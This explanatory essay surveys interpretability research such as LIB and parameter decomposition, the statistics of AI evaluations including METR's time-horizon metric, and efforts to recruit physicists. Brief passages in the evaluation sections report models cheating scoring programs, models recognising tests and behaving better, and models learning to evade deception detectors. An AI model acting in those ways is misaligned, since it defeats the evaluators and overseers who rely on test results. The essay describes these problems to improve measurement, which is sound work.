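Even a complete map of a network's belief states would not show which parts of the network do which jobs. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated inputs, so in 2024 a team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to use the theory of degeneracy to derive better parts than single neurons. The method had some success on two small networks but failed on language models. Several members of the team then started again from a different idea.

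### Removing the freedom that hides structure

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that degeneracy hides a network's structure. If many parameter settings compute the same thing, which one training reaches is partly arbitrary, and some of its patterns don't affect the output.

Suppose the second neuron in a layer always has twice the activation of the first, so the two activations are $a$ and $2a$. A neuron in the next layer adds them up with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and gets

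$$w_1 a + w_2(2a) = (w_1 + 2w_2)\,a$$

If two activations are always $a$ and $2a$, the weights (3, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 2) all give $3a$, even though they look like three different circuits. To remove this ambiguity, one can change coordinates, measuring activations along (1, 2), the only direction in which they vary, and dropping the perpendicular direction.

The team identified two other sources of this freedom. Activations can vary in a direction that later layers ignore, and several ReLU neurons can switch on for exactly the same inputs. The team also argued, but did not prove, that networks made of separate modules are more degenerate, so training should favour them. If so, a language model described in the right coordinates might separate into modules that people could study one at a time.

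Singular learning theory needed some changes for this purpose. Two networks can have the same loss and still do different things, so Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the loss with a measure of how far a network's outputs move from the original ones. They also counted parameter settings that behave nearly the same, not only those that behave identically. They say it is an open problem how much difference to allow.

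### The Local Interaction Basis

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) turned part of this theory into a procedure called LIB. LIB deals with activations that never vary and directions that later layers ignore, but not with the ReLU neurons.

1. In each layer, run principal component analysis (PCA) on the activations. Drop the directions with almost no variation and rescale the others so that all vary equally.
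2. Starting at the last layer and working backwards, calculate how much each feature of the next layer changes when each direction in this layer changes slightly. Stack these derivatives for all inputs into one tall matrix.
3. Apply a singular value decomposition to the matrix. This gives a new set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly they affect the next layer. Drop those with almost no effect and scale the rest by their effect.
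4. Draw a graph with the new directions as points and the strength of their influence on one another as connecting lines. Then look for groups of points that connect mainly to each other.

For example, suppose that two directions in one layer determine two features in the next:

$$y_1 = 2x_1 + 2x_2 \qquad\qquad y_2 = x_1 - x_2$$

Both features depend on both directions, so the graph has four connections. The singular value decomposition gives the directions $s = (x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $d = (x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt2$. In these coordinates $y_1 = 2\sqrt2\,s$ and $y_2 = \sqrt2\,d$, so only two connections remain. In a real network the derivatives differ from one input to the next, so a single rotation must be used for all of them. The team had no proof that its choice produces the fewest connections.

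The mathematics is mostly undergraduate linear algebra. The clearest loan from physics is a way to save computing time. In a transformer, step 2 needs derivatives for every pair of positions in the text as well as every pair of features, which is too many to calculate separately. Physicists who simulate quarks have a similar problem, and they solve it with random signs. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are each +1 or −1 at random, then

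$$(r_1 a + r_2 b)^2 = a^2 + b^2 + 2r_1r_2\,ab$$

The last term is positive as often as it is negative, so it averages out. This lets one estimate a sum of squares without calculating each square, and the team found that the results were accurate.

### Two small networks and two language models

The first test used five transformers trained on addition modulo 113. Researchers already knew that such networks use waves of a few frequencies, so the team could check whether each LIB direction carried a single frequency. They compared LIB with PCA.

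LIB was better than PCA at leaving out directions the network doesn't use. Across the five networks, about 14 of the PCA directions in the middle layer had no apparent effect on the output, compared with 3 of the LIB directions. The other results were mixed. LIB directions were more likely than PCA directions to carry a single frequency in only one of the five networks. To count the connections that matter, the team deleted them from the weakest up while accuracy stayed above 99.9 per cent. LIB needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention step in all five networks, but across the other half of the layer it needed fewer in only three. The search for modules separated the frequencies only some of the time.

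The second test, on small image classifiers, went better. These networks sorted pictures into six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. LIB needed fewer connections than PCA in every layer of every network, and 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep nearly all the accuracy. LIB also found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several. When the team set that direction to its typical value for the correct group, accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. This gave the network information about the correct group, but it could raise accuracy only if the network used that direction to tell animals from vehicles.

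LIB's advantage over PCA nearly disappeared on language models. In GPT-2 small, the four most important LIB directions tracked how far into the text a token was, and PCA gave similar directions. The team couldn't interpret most of the others. One responded most strongly to the start of surnames and brand names such as "Tupperware", but also to tokens that were neither. With either method, the team could delete 80 to 95 per cent of the connections before the loss rose by 0.1. LIB did slightly better, but the difference was noisy. No modules appeared. On a much smaller model that writes children's stories, LIB consistently needed fewer connections, perhaps because the team had used more data. They decided not to repeat this on GPT-2 because even a similar gain would have left far too many connections to interpret.

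The team concluded that LIB was promising on toy models but had not achieved its goal on language models. They suspected the cause was LIB's assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Many researchers think language models violate this assumption through superposition, in which a network stores extra features in overlapping directions. If a layer has more features than axes, no rotation can give each feature its own axis.

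### Whether an earlier test would have helped

The published result is more useful than most failures because it can help other groups avoid repeating the work. The paper identifies the assumption that probably failed, gives the measures, and reports that the best-looking graph came from the most favourable of five networks.

The work on LIB may still have taken more effort than necessary. The assumption was already in doubt, since sparse autoencoders, which allow more features than dimensions, had found many interpretable features by 2023. Bushnaq and colleagues knew this but chose the assumption for its simplicity. They judged the autoencoder features easier to interpret than LIB's, but measured LIB only against PCA. A smaller test would have been to carry out the first three steps on GPT-2 small and check which inputs activate the directions. That takes about 24 hours on a high-end GPU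 and doesn't require the graph, the search for modules or most of the software.

However, the team had already tested earlier versions of LIB on GPT-2 small, as well as on modular addition and handwritten digits, so it is hard to say how much sooner they could have stopped. They might also have blamed a poor early result on a bug in the code or a shortage of data. Theory-first projects often have this problem, because people with good reasons to expect a method to work can justify continuing to repair it.

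### Splitting the parameters instead

Four of the ten LIB authors were among the five who proposed a replacement in January 2025. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, gave up looking for coordinates for the activations. They treated all of a network's parameters as one long list of numbers and tried to write it as a sum of simpler lists, called components. The method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, has three requirements:

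- The components add up to the original parameters.
- As few of them as possible are needed for any one input.
- Each is as simple as possible.

If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, for example, one component should hold that fact, even if that component is spread over many neurons and layers. Removing the component should change the output when the fact is relevant and have no effect otherwise. There can be more components than dimensions, so superposition is no longer an obstacle.

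The team tested this only on toy models, but chose ones that included superposition and whose true parts they already knew. The method recovered those parts with small errors. Five months later, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) explained in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* why it was impractical. Every component took as much memory as the whole network, researchers had to guess in advance how many components each input needs, and the gradients used to estimate which components mattered were often unreliable.

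Their new version splits each matrix of parameters into pieces that read one direction and write another:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Here $v_c$ is the direction that piece $c$ reads and $u_c$ the direction it writes. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, but specifying one piece of it takes only 3,840 numbers. For each input, a small extra network gives each piece an importance $g$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by a random number between $g$ and 1 and penalises any change in the output. So a piece can be set to any strength between 0 and 1 without changing the output if its importance is 0, but must stay at full strength if its importance is 1.

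The random strengths matter because removing all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once is too easy a test. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a number and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the number unchanged, so both seem unimportant, but removing only one changes it by 5.

### A whole language model

The first two papers contained no language models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, who had by then moved to the interpretability company Goodfire, applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They replaced some of the random strengths with an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination of strengths.

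The result had about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed 205 on average for each token. Many had recognisable functions, such as responding to the word "it" or to opening brackets. With every piece at full strength, the loss was 2.72, against 2.71 for the original model. When the unimportant pieces were set to random strengths, the loss was 2.84, which the original model had reached after 27 per cent of its training.

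The adversary is the most important addition, as an example in the online version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* shows. After "The princess lost", the model gives the word "her" a probability of 0.586. The team looked for the pieces responsible, once without the adversary and once with it. The table gives the probability of "her" when the selected pieces stay at full strength.

| Pieces selected | Others removed | Others at random strengths | Others set by the adversary |
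|---|---|---|---|
| 6, without the adversary | 0.895 | 0.969 | under 0.0005 |
| 150, with the adversary | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six pieces suggest a simple explanation, in which one path carries the information that "princess" is female and another uses the fact that a pronoun often follows "lost". These pieces are enough to produce the answer, but the model also uses many others. Most methods for finding circuits don't use an adversary, so the team suspects that many published circuits are also too small. Similarly, most of the ablations in the dispute over group multiplication were compatible with two different explanations.

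The decomposition itself does not fully pass this test. A short search by the adversary changes the model's output moderately, and a search 16 times as long changes it beyond recognition. The team doesn't know how resistant a decomposition should be, because a strong enough adversary can exploit random interference that has nothing to do with how the network works. In a forum post on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they traced an odd result in their 2025 paper to a mathematical bug.

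The same post calls the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. The first outside test at that scale was discouraging. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, split one matrix in each of three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. A language model then received four texts that activate a piece of the matrix and one that doesn't, and had to pick the odd one out, which guessing would get right 20 per cent of the time.

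| Correct answers (%) | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire's method | 37 | 20 | 22 |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 68 | 62 | 57 |

Cao and colleagues may have tuned Goodfire's method less well than their own, and Goodfire designed its version for whole networks. Still, Cao and colleagues' explanation is plausible. Goodfire's method judges a piece by its effect on the model's final output, which is a weak signal when many layers separate the two. Cao and colleagues train each piece to reproduce the output of its own matrix, and tie it to a feature like those sparse autoencoders find. They also left out the requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, after finding its effects mixed or harmful. So the version that works on larger models has dropped much of the original theory, and its pieces may be easier to interpret without being the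 parts the network actually uses.

### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

While this work was under way, Neel Nanda, who had reverse-engineered the clock networks and leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, stopped aiming for complete explanations. Nanda told Rob Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead, mainly because models are too messy for anyone to understand enough of them to give robust guarantees (*Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*). Nanda was also impressed by how well simple tools work, and told 80,000 Hours of becoming "a big convert to probes". In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's study of whether Claude could tell it was being tested, in which adding a direction to the activations worked better than more complex methods.

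The team's manifesto, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), turns this into rules for choosing research. Under these rules, researchers should pick a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem, try the simplest methods first, and invent new ones only when those fail. Curiosity-driven work is still welcome, but because it easily gets sidetracked, researchers should set a time limit and test the results on a task at the end.

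Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares simple methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which reveals wrong assumptions the programmer never thought to check. Future systems may also be very different from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to see when it will stop working. Gao lists parameter decomposition, singular learning theory and computational mechanics among the promising directions.

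Gao also denies that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can measure whether a proposed circuit accounts for a model's behaviour, and every existing method still scores zero on the strictest such tests, which leaves plenty of room to improve. Critics could read that zero as evidence for their side. One commenter objected that answering even one question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. Another defended Gao by arguing that simple detectors are limited, because a model trained against a deception detector may learn to deceive in ways the detector misses.

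The two sides disagree more about what to expect than about what to fund, and the first of those commenters wanted ambitious projects to continue as part of a mix. The history of LIB supports Nanda's rules, since a time limit and a simple task on GPT-2 would probably have ended the project sooner. But the same rules might also have ended work on parameter decomposition, which took more than a year after its first paper to be applied to a complete language model.

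Parameter decomposition has a mixed record on practical tasks so far. The Goodfire team edited one piece by hand so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. LoRA, a standard way to retrain part of a model with little compute, did this better and with fewer side effects when trained on 947 examples, even though the team had picked a task that suited decomposition. With only 10 examples, LoRA changed unrelated text more than the manual edit did. In a later experiment on the same model, *Fine-tuning with parameter decomposition*, the author used as few as four German tokens to adjust the strength of a single piece associated with German. This hardly affected French and Spanish, whereas LoRA disturbed both. The author admits that the comparison is a little unfair, because the decomposition had already used plenty of German text.

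## What statistics and measurement practice bring to AI evaluations

An evaluation usually counts how often a model succeeds or misbehaves, without examining its internals. Many AI companies have committed to using such results to decide which safeguards a model needs, so it matters how much chance could have affected them. Estimating this takes a little statistics, which most physicists learn in laboratory courses. Judging whether a result measures anything worth knowing is much harder, and physics training prepares people for only part of it.

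### Error bars on a test score

Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of 200 questions correctly. Treat the questions as a random sample from a much larger set that someone could have asked. The standard error, which is roughly how far a sample of this size typically lands from the score on the whole set, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 53 to 67 per cent. Getting the standard error down to one point would take 2,400 questions.

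This formula assumes that the questions are independent, which is false for many tests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong, so each extra question about that passage adds less information than an independent question would. If the 200 questions come in 40 groups of five, and scores within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples and the standard error rises to 6 points. On DROP, a real test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the groups raised Miller's standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

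Comparing two models question by question can reduce the standard error of the difference between their scores. Suppose one model scores 60 per cent on 200 questions and a second scores 65 per cent on the same questions. Someone who knows only the two totals gets a standard error of 4.8 points for the difference, so the 5-point lead could easily be luck. The results for each question show that the second model got 16 questions right that the first got wrong, and missed 6 that the first got right. Because the models had the same result on the other 178, the standard error falls to 2.3 points, less than half the lead. Publishing the result for each question makes this comparison about as precise as publishing only the totals for four times as many questions.

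Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a model may get a question right on one try and wrong on the next. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent across questions, averaging four tries per question halves the variance of the score, and no number of tries can remove more than two-thirds of it. Switching the randomness off instead leaves the score in this example exactly as noisy as one from a single random try. A question that the model would get right 60 per cent of the time now counts as a certain success, and repeating the test can no longer reduce the noise.

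The formula breaks down when a model never fails, because it then gives a standard error of zero. Safety researchers often face this case. A model that misbehaves in 1 per cent of situations would still pass all 300 of 300 independent tests about 5 per cent of the time, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. A perfect record on 300 tests therefore only just rules out a failure rate of 1 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

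Miller wrote in 2024 that error bars were "noticeably absent" from traditional question-and-answer tests, and that developers usually put the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be chance. Meta's report on Llama 3 was one exception, but Miller thought its intervals were probably too narrow for the reading tests, where Meta ignored the grouping of questions, and too wide for tests that give partial credit. Conferences now ask authors about error bars. The author checklist printed with *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes questions about whether the results have them, how they were calculated and which sources of variation they cover. The checklist is evidence of what conferences want, but not of how many authors comply.

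### Measuring ability in hours

A score of 60 per cent means little to someone who hasn't seen the questions, and a test no longer distinguishes between models once they reach 95 per cent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed a scale that avoids both problems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent. AI agents tend to finish such tasks several times faster than a person would, so the time horizon is not how long an AI can work alone, although people often read it that way.

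METR began with 170 tasks. One is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person 3 seconds. Another is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), and a third is to write a much faster version of a program that tests trading strategies (8 hours). METR paid skilled professionals to do the tasks while being timed, and collected over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. For example, three successes in 30, 60 and 120 minutes give a length of 60 minutes, while an ordinary average would give 70.

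Each model then attempted every task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, the team fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success on a task of length $t$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The fit chooses the two numbers $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed successes and failures most probable. When $t = h$ the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50 per cent time horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of one hour and $\beta = 1$, the curve gives:

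| Task length | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 98% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 11% |

This model's 80 per cent horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon. The real ratio was between a quarter and a sixth.

Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. The points lay near a straight line, which indicates exponential growth. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, doubling every 207 days, or about seven months. The team estimated a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time by repeating the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of task families, tasks and attempts. This method accounts for grouping in the data, as Miller recommends.

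### A moving doubling time

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again.

| Doubling time in days | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The first row hardly tests the new suite, because METR reused its old measurements for models from before 2023. In the other rows, growth looks faster with the new tasks. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214.

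Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of row. Going from o3's 110 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes six and a half doublings. A model would reach that length in December 2028 if each doubling takes 207 days, in August 2027 at 131 days, and in November 2026 at 89 days.

METR then found that its own fit had included an unjustified penalty on steep curves, of a kind common in machine learning. Removing it in March 2026 lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, a small change compared with the existing uncertainty. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR had already put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because few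 of the tasks are long enough to test such a model. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable with the 228-task suite.

### Who timed the tasks, and which curve fits

Critics of the time horizon have mostly asked whether METR chose and timed its tasks well, and METR's staff have raised many of the same objections. In a review of the modelling, METR (2026) identified the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. A different sample of tasks could easily halve or double a model's horizon. METR argues that an easy batch of tasks raises every model's horizon, so the trend across models is more reliable than any one model's horizon.

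That answer works for errors that affect short and long tasks alike, but not for errors specific to long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and researchers estimated the times for the rest. If they overestimated long tasks by a factor of two, the measured progress of recent models would include up to one doubling that never happened. That hardly matters against the roughly eleven doublings since 2019, but it would noticeably distort the trend for a single year.

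Even the measured times are rough. METR calculates that 80 per cent of attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest times in noisy data are usually exaggerated, because a time is more likely to rank among the longest if noise has inflated it. To gauge the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that correcting for the noise would lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, with a plausible range of 0 to 60 per cent.

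METR also introduces a bias in the opposite direction by ignoring failed human attempts. Its reason is that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the failed attempts and got horizons 28 to 47 per cent longer. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of this analysis. If stronger people took on the harder tasks, the doubling time could be wrong too, but ErnestScribbler did not test this.

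Fitting a logistic curve can give a model a shorter time horizon when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed at very easy tasks. When METR replaced its failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Those few failures had made the original curve shallow, and a shallow curve stays higher at long task lengths, where there are hardly any tasks to correct it. Forcing all models to share one slope reduces this problem, and it also gave the best predictions for task families left out of the fit.

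Physics offers a different curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) treats failure like radioactive decay, with the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, so that

$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

Simple decay needs one number per model, where METR's logistic curve uses two, and it predicts that the 80 per cent horizon should be about a third (0.32) of the 50 per cent horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured a quarter to a sixth, so simple decay doesn't quite fit. Perhaps agents that survive the start of a task are less likely to fail later, or tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The second explanation has some support. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also tried a more flexible curve that lets the risk of failure change during the task, and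 it predicted about as well as the logistic one. There are too few tasks to tell which curve is right.

### Difficulty without a clock

Psychologists have worked on a version of this problem for decades, because two students who sit different exams still need comparable marks. Their solution, item response theory, gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty. In the simplest version,

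$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{ability} - \text{difficulty}$$

and both numbers come from the pattern of who answered what. Kwa and colleagues credit this theory as their inspiration. They changed it by using human time as the measure of difficulty, which gives the scale a unit that everyone understands.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked whether the time a task takes a human can stand in for its difficulty for an AI. They used METR's data on 26 models to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks is for an AI, then compared those estimates with human time. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time over most of the range, but it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's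 chart. Their curves had better estimated scores than a version of METR's on all twelve measures of prediction they used, with most of the improvement coming from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

One analysis found that repeated attempts at the same task add less information than they appear to. If attempts were independent, a model would succeed every time or fail every time on about 60 per cent of tasks, but the observed figure was 83 per cent. Testing a model on more tasks is therefore usually better than giving it more tries at the same ones.

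In Nguyen and Fithian's strangest result, the ability scores, once rescaled, almost match METR's own horizon estimates, and they match them more closely than the improved horizons do. METR's chart may show the growth in ability well even if its labels in hours are partly wrong.

Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that AI capability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which always means the same amount of warming. Nobody can therefore say how much better one model is than another, or whether capability itself grows exponentially. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes illustrates the problem. Physicists once had a similar difficulty, because thermometers filled with different liquids disagree slightly between their fixed points. Thermodynamics eventually supplied a temperature scale that doesn't depend on the liquid. AI researchers have no comparable theory, so they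 have to choose a scale for its usefulness. Hours are probably more useful than an abstract index for deciding when a model could do a week of unsupervised work.

Statisticians can also do more with small samples than METR's original method does. Suppose an AI model passes both of the only two tasks in a family. Its raw score is 100 per cent, but two tasks are too few to make that estimate reliable. A hierarchical model treats the family as one of many and pulls the estimate towards the general average. If the average is 50 per cent and the other families carry as much weight as four extra attempts, the estimate becomes (2 + 2)/(2 + 4), or 67 per cent. The Bayesian version produces a range of plausible values for every model, family and task. The UK AI Security Institute released a framework of this kind, HiBayES, in 2025. Nguyen and Fithian's main model is also hierarchical, with separate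 random effects for families and tasks.

The main drawback of METR's approach is that it requires timing people. *BRIDGE* (2026) objects that this ties every benchmark to its own human study, and proposes predicting human times from models' performance instead. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used a language model to estimate human times for a quite different set of machine learning problems, and found a doubling time of about five months. That is close to METR's figure of 131 days since 2023, though estimated times are less trustworthy than measured ones.

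### Tidy tasks and real work

Unlike most work, METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions, and can be scored by a program. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as changing conditions or limited resources, and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. Performance on messy and tidy tasks improved at similar rates, which is METR's best evidence that the trend applies more widely. But even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, and METR has since found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

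How long a task takes a human also depends on who does it. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. AI agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. A "two-hour task" therefore takes a newcomer two hours, and at those ratios someone who knows the code might need 7 to 24 minutes. METR acknowledges this and compares the people it timed to new hires.

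One of the metric's main authors notes, in a list of its limits published by METR (2026), that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software. The same author explains that the bias towards tidy tasks is hard to remove because AI companies can train a model on anything that a program can score. Automatic tests therefore tend to favour the skills that training has improved most. The research group Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

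AI companies' internal data now allow a more direct comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how its own researchers use coding agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex programming tasks for the software that runs models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that METR's trend implies 80 per cent horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI found internally, and 41 times as long as Google did. Naam had to extrapolate the METR figures from another capability index, so the comparison is stronger evidence against forecasts than against METR's measurements. Models also fell short at Epoch AI, where *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026)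 tested six of them on the organisation's real tasks and none met the standard it expects of employees.

METR responded in November by adding longer and more open-ended tasks to its measurements (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, models had to design new evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while some other abilities kept growing exponentially.

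A randomised experiment avoids having to convert task length into usefulness. The pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster, and randomly assigned them to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment also guards against selection effects, such as better programmers choosing the better model. However, the result covers only one task, which suits AI unusually well.

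Safety work often needs far higher reliability than 50 or 80 per cent. The METR author estimates that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, which matches the calculation for a model that never fails. The tasks would also have to be almost flawless. If 2 per cent were broken, no model could score above 98 per cent, and the measured 99 per cent horizon would be zero for every model.

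### Problems that particles don't cause

Physicists distinguish random errors, which shrink as they collect more data, from systematic errors, which don't. This habit carries over well to AI evaluations, where much of the work is looking for systematic errors, though several of the most important ones have no counterpart in physics.

A model may score well on an evaluation because it saw the answers in training. About 15 per cent of the tasks in METR's suite are public, and excluding them lowers Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that the model is good at optimisation problems, which several of the public tasks are. Both explanations predict the same scores on these tasks, so testing which is right would take new private tasks of the same kind rather than more runs.

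The result also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and passes its actions to the computer. A statement of GPT-4o's ability is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the tools, which isn't true of a physical constant such as the electron's charge. When METR moved the same tasks to a new system, GPT-4o's estimated horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Those differences are within the error bars, but a question-by-question comparison showed that GPT-4o and o3 did do better on the old system. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objected that METR didn't test models inside Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that produced much of the practical improvement in 2025. METR now includes both among the scaffolds it chooses from.

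Models sometimes cheat by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, then has several people review them and correct the scores.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. This is especially serious for evaluations of what a model tends to do, because a perfect record could come from a safe model or from one that recognises tests. Statistical conclusions from 300 clean trials assume that the trials resemble ordinary use, which may be false if the model can tell them apart. Physicists often hide results from themselves until an analysis is finished, so that their hopes don't influence it, but the particles they study can't recognise an experiment. Psychologists' experience is closer to what evaluators need, because they have to disguise experiments from participants.

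A model may also answer a question correctly once and then fail when someone repeats or rewords it. Suppose a model gets 97 per cent of a set of easy questions right on a single try, and a tester then counts a question only if the model answers five versions of it correctly. If the errors always fall on the same questions, the score stays at 97 per cent. If every answer independently has a 3 per cent chance of being wrong, the score drops to about 86 per cent, because $0.97^5 \approx 0.86$. Testers can't distinguish these cases from a single try per question, although users could learn to avoid the failures only in the first case.

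### Where the methods come from

Little public evidence connects any of this work to training in physics. Miller's paper lists Anthropic as the employer but doesn't mention a degree. Nearly all of Kwa's co-authors list only METR as their affiliation, and their paper describes the education of the people they timed in more detail than their own. Nguyen and Fithian are in Berkeley's statistics department, which fits their work.

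Miller credits social scientists with the correction for grouped questions. Item response theory comes from psychology, as does construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users think it measures. Nguyen and Fithian's checklist for time horizons is mostly about construct validity. Someone with a physics degree would already know how to calculate a standard error and fit a curve on a logarithmic scale, and would know to distrust extrapolations, but would probably have to learn the rest.

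Software engineers keep evaluation systems running and repair faulty tasks, which neither group is trained to do. METR's roughly 1,000 runs for a new model should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes one or two weeks, partly because the systems that run the tasks break down or the tasks need repair. In the January 2026 revision, METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53 others, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. Someone had to read the tasks, run them and look at what the models had done to find those faults, which error bars would not have revealed.

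## The case for recruiting physicists, and what employers say they need

People worried about AI risk have wanted to recruit physicists for at least ten years, even though physicists would have to learn much of what evaluation work requires. In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, the head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), asked Jared Kaplan how to recruit them. Kaplan was then an assistant professor of physics at Johns Hopkins University, and he co-wrote the paper on scaling laws four years later.

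### Kaplan's advice in 2016

According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2016), Kaplan thought undergraduates and new graduate students were more willing than postdocs to change career, but that their talent was harder to judge because they lacked a postdoc's track record. Physicists who want to leave the field have reasons to keep quiet about it, especially early in their careers, so recruiters can't easily find them.

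Kaplan thought a two-day conference might help recruit physicists. Graduate students would probably come, and so might some established physicists, who were unlikely to switch fields themselves but could tell younger colleagues about the option. In one version of the plan, the organisers would first win over a few senior physicists at a small meeting, then have them speak at a larger one for juniors. Anyone interested could get a fellowship, a scholarship to study machine learning, or help finding job interviews. Kaplan also suggested a summer programme for undergraduates, which would be fairly cheap.

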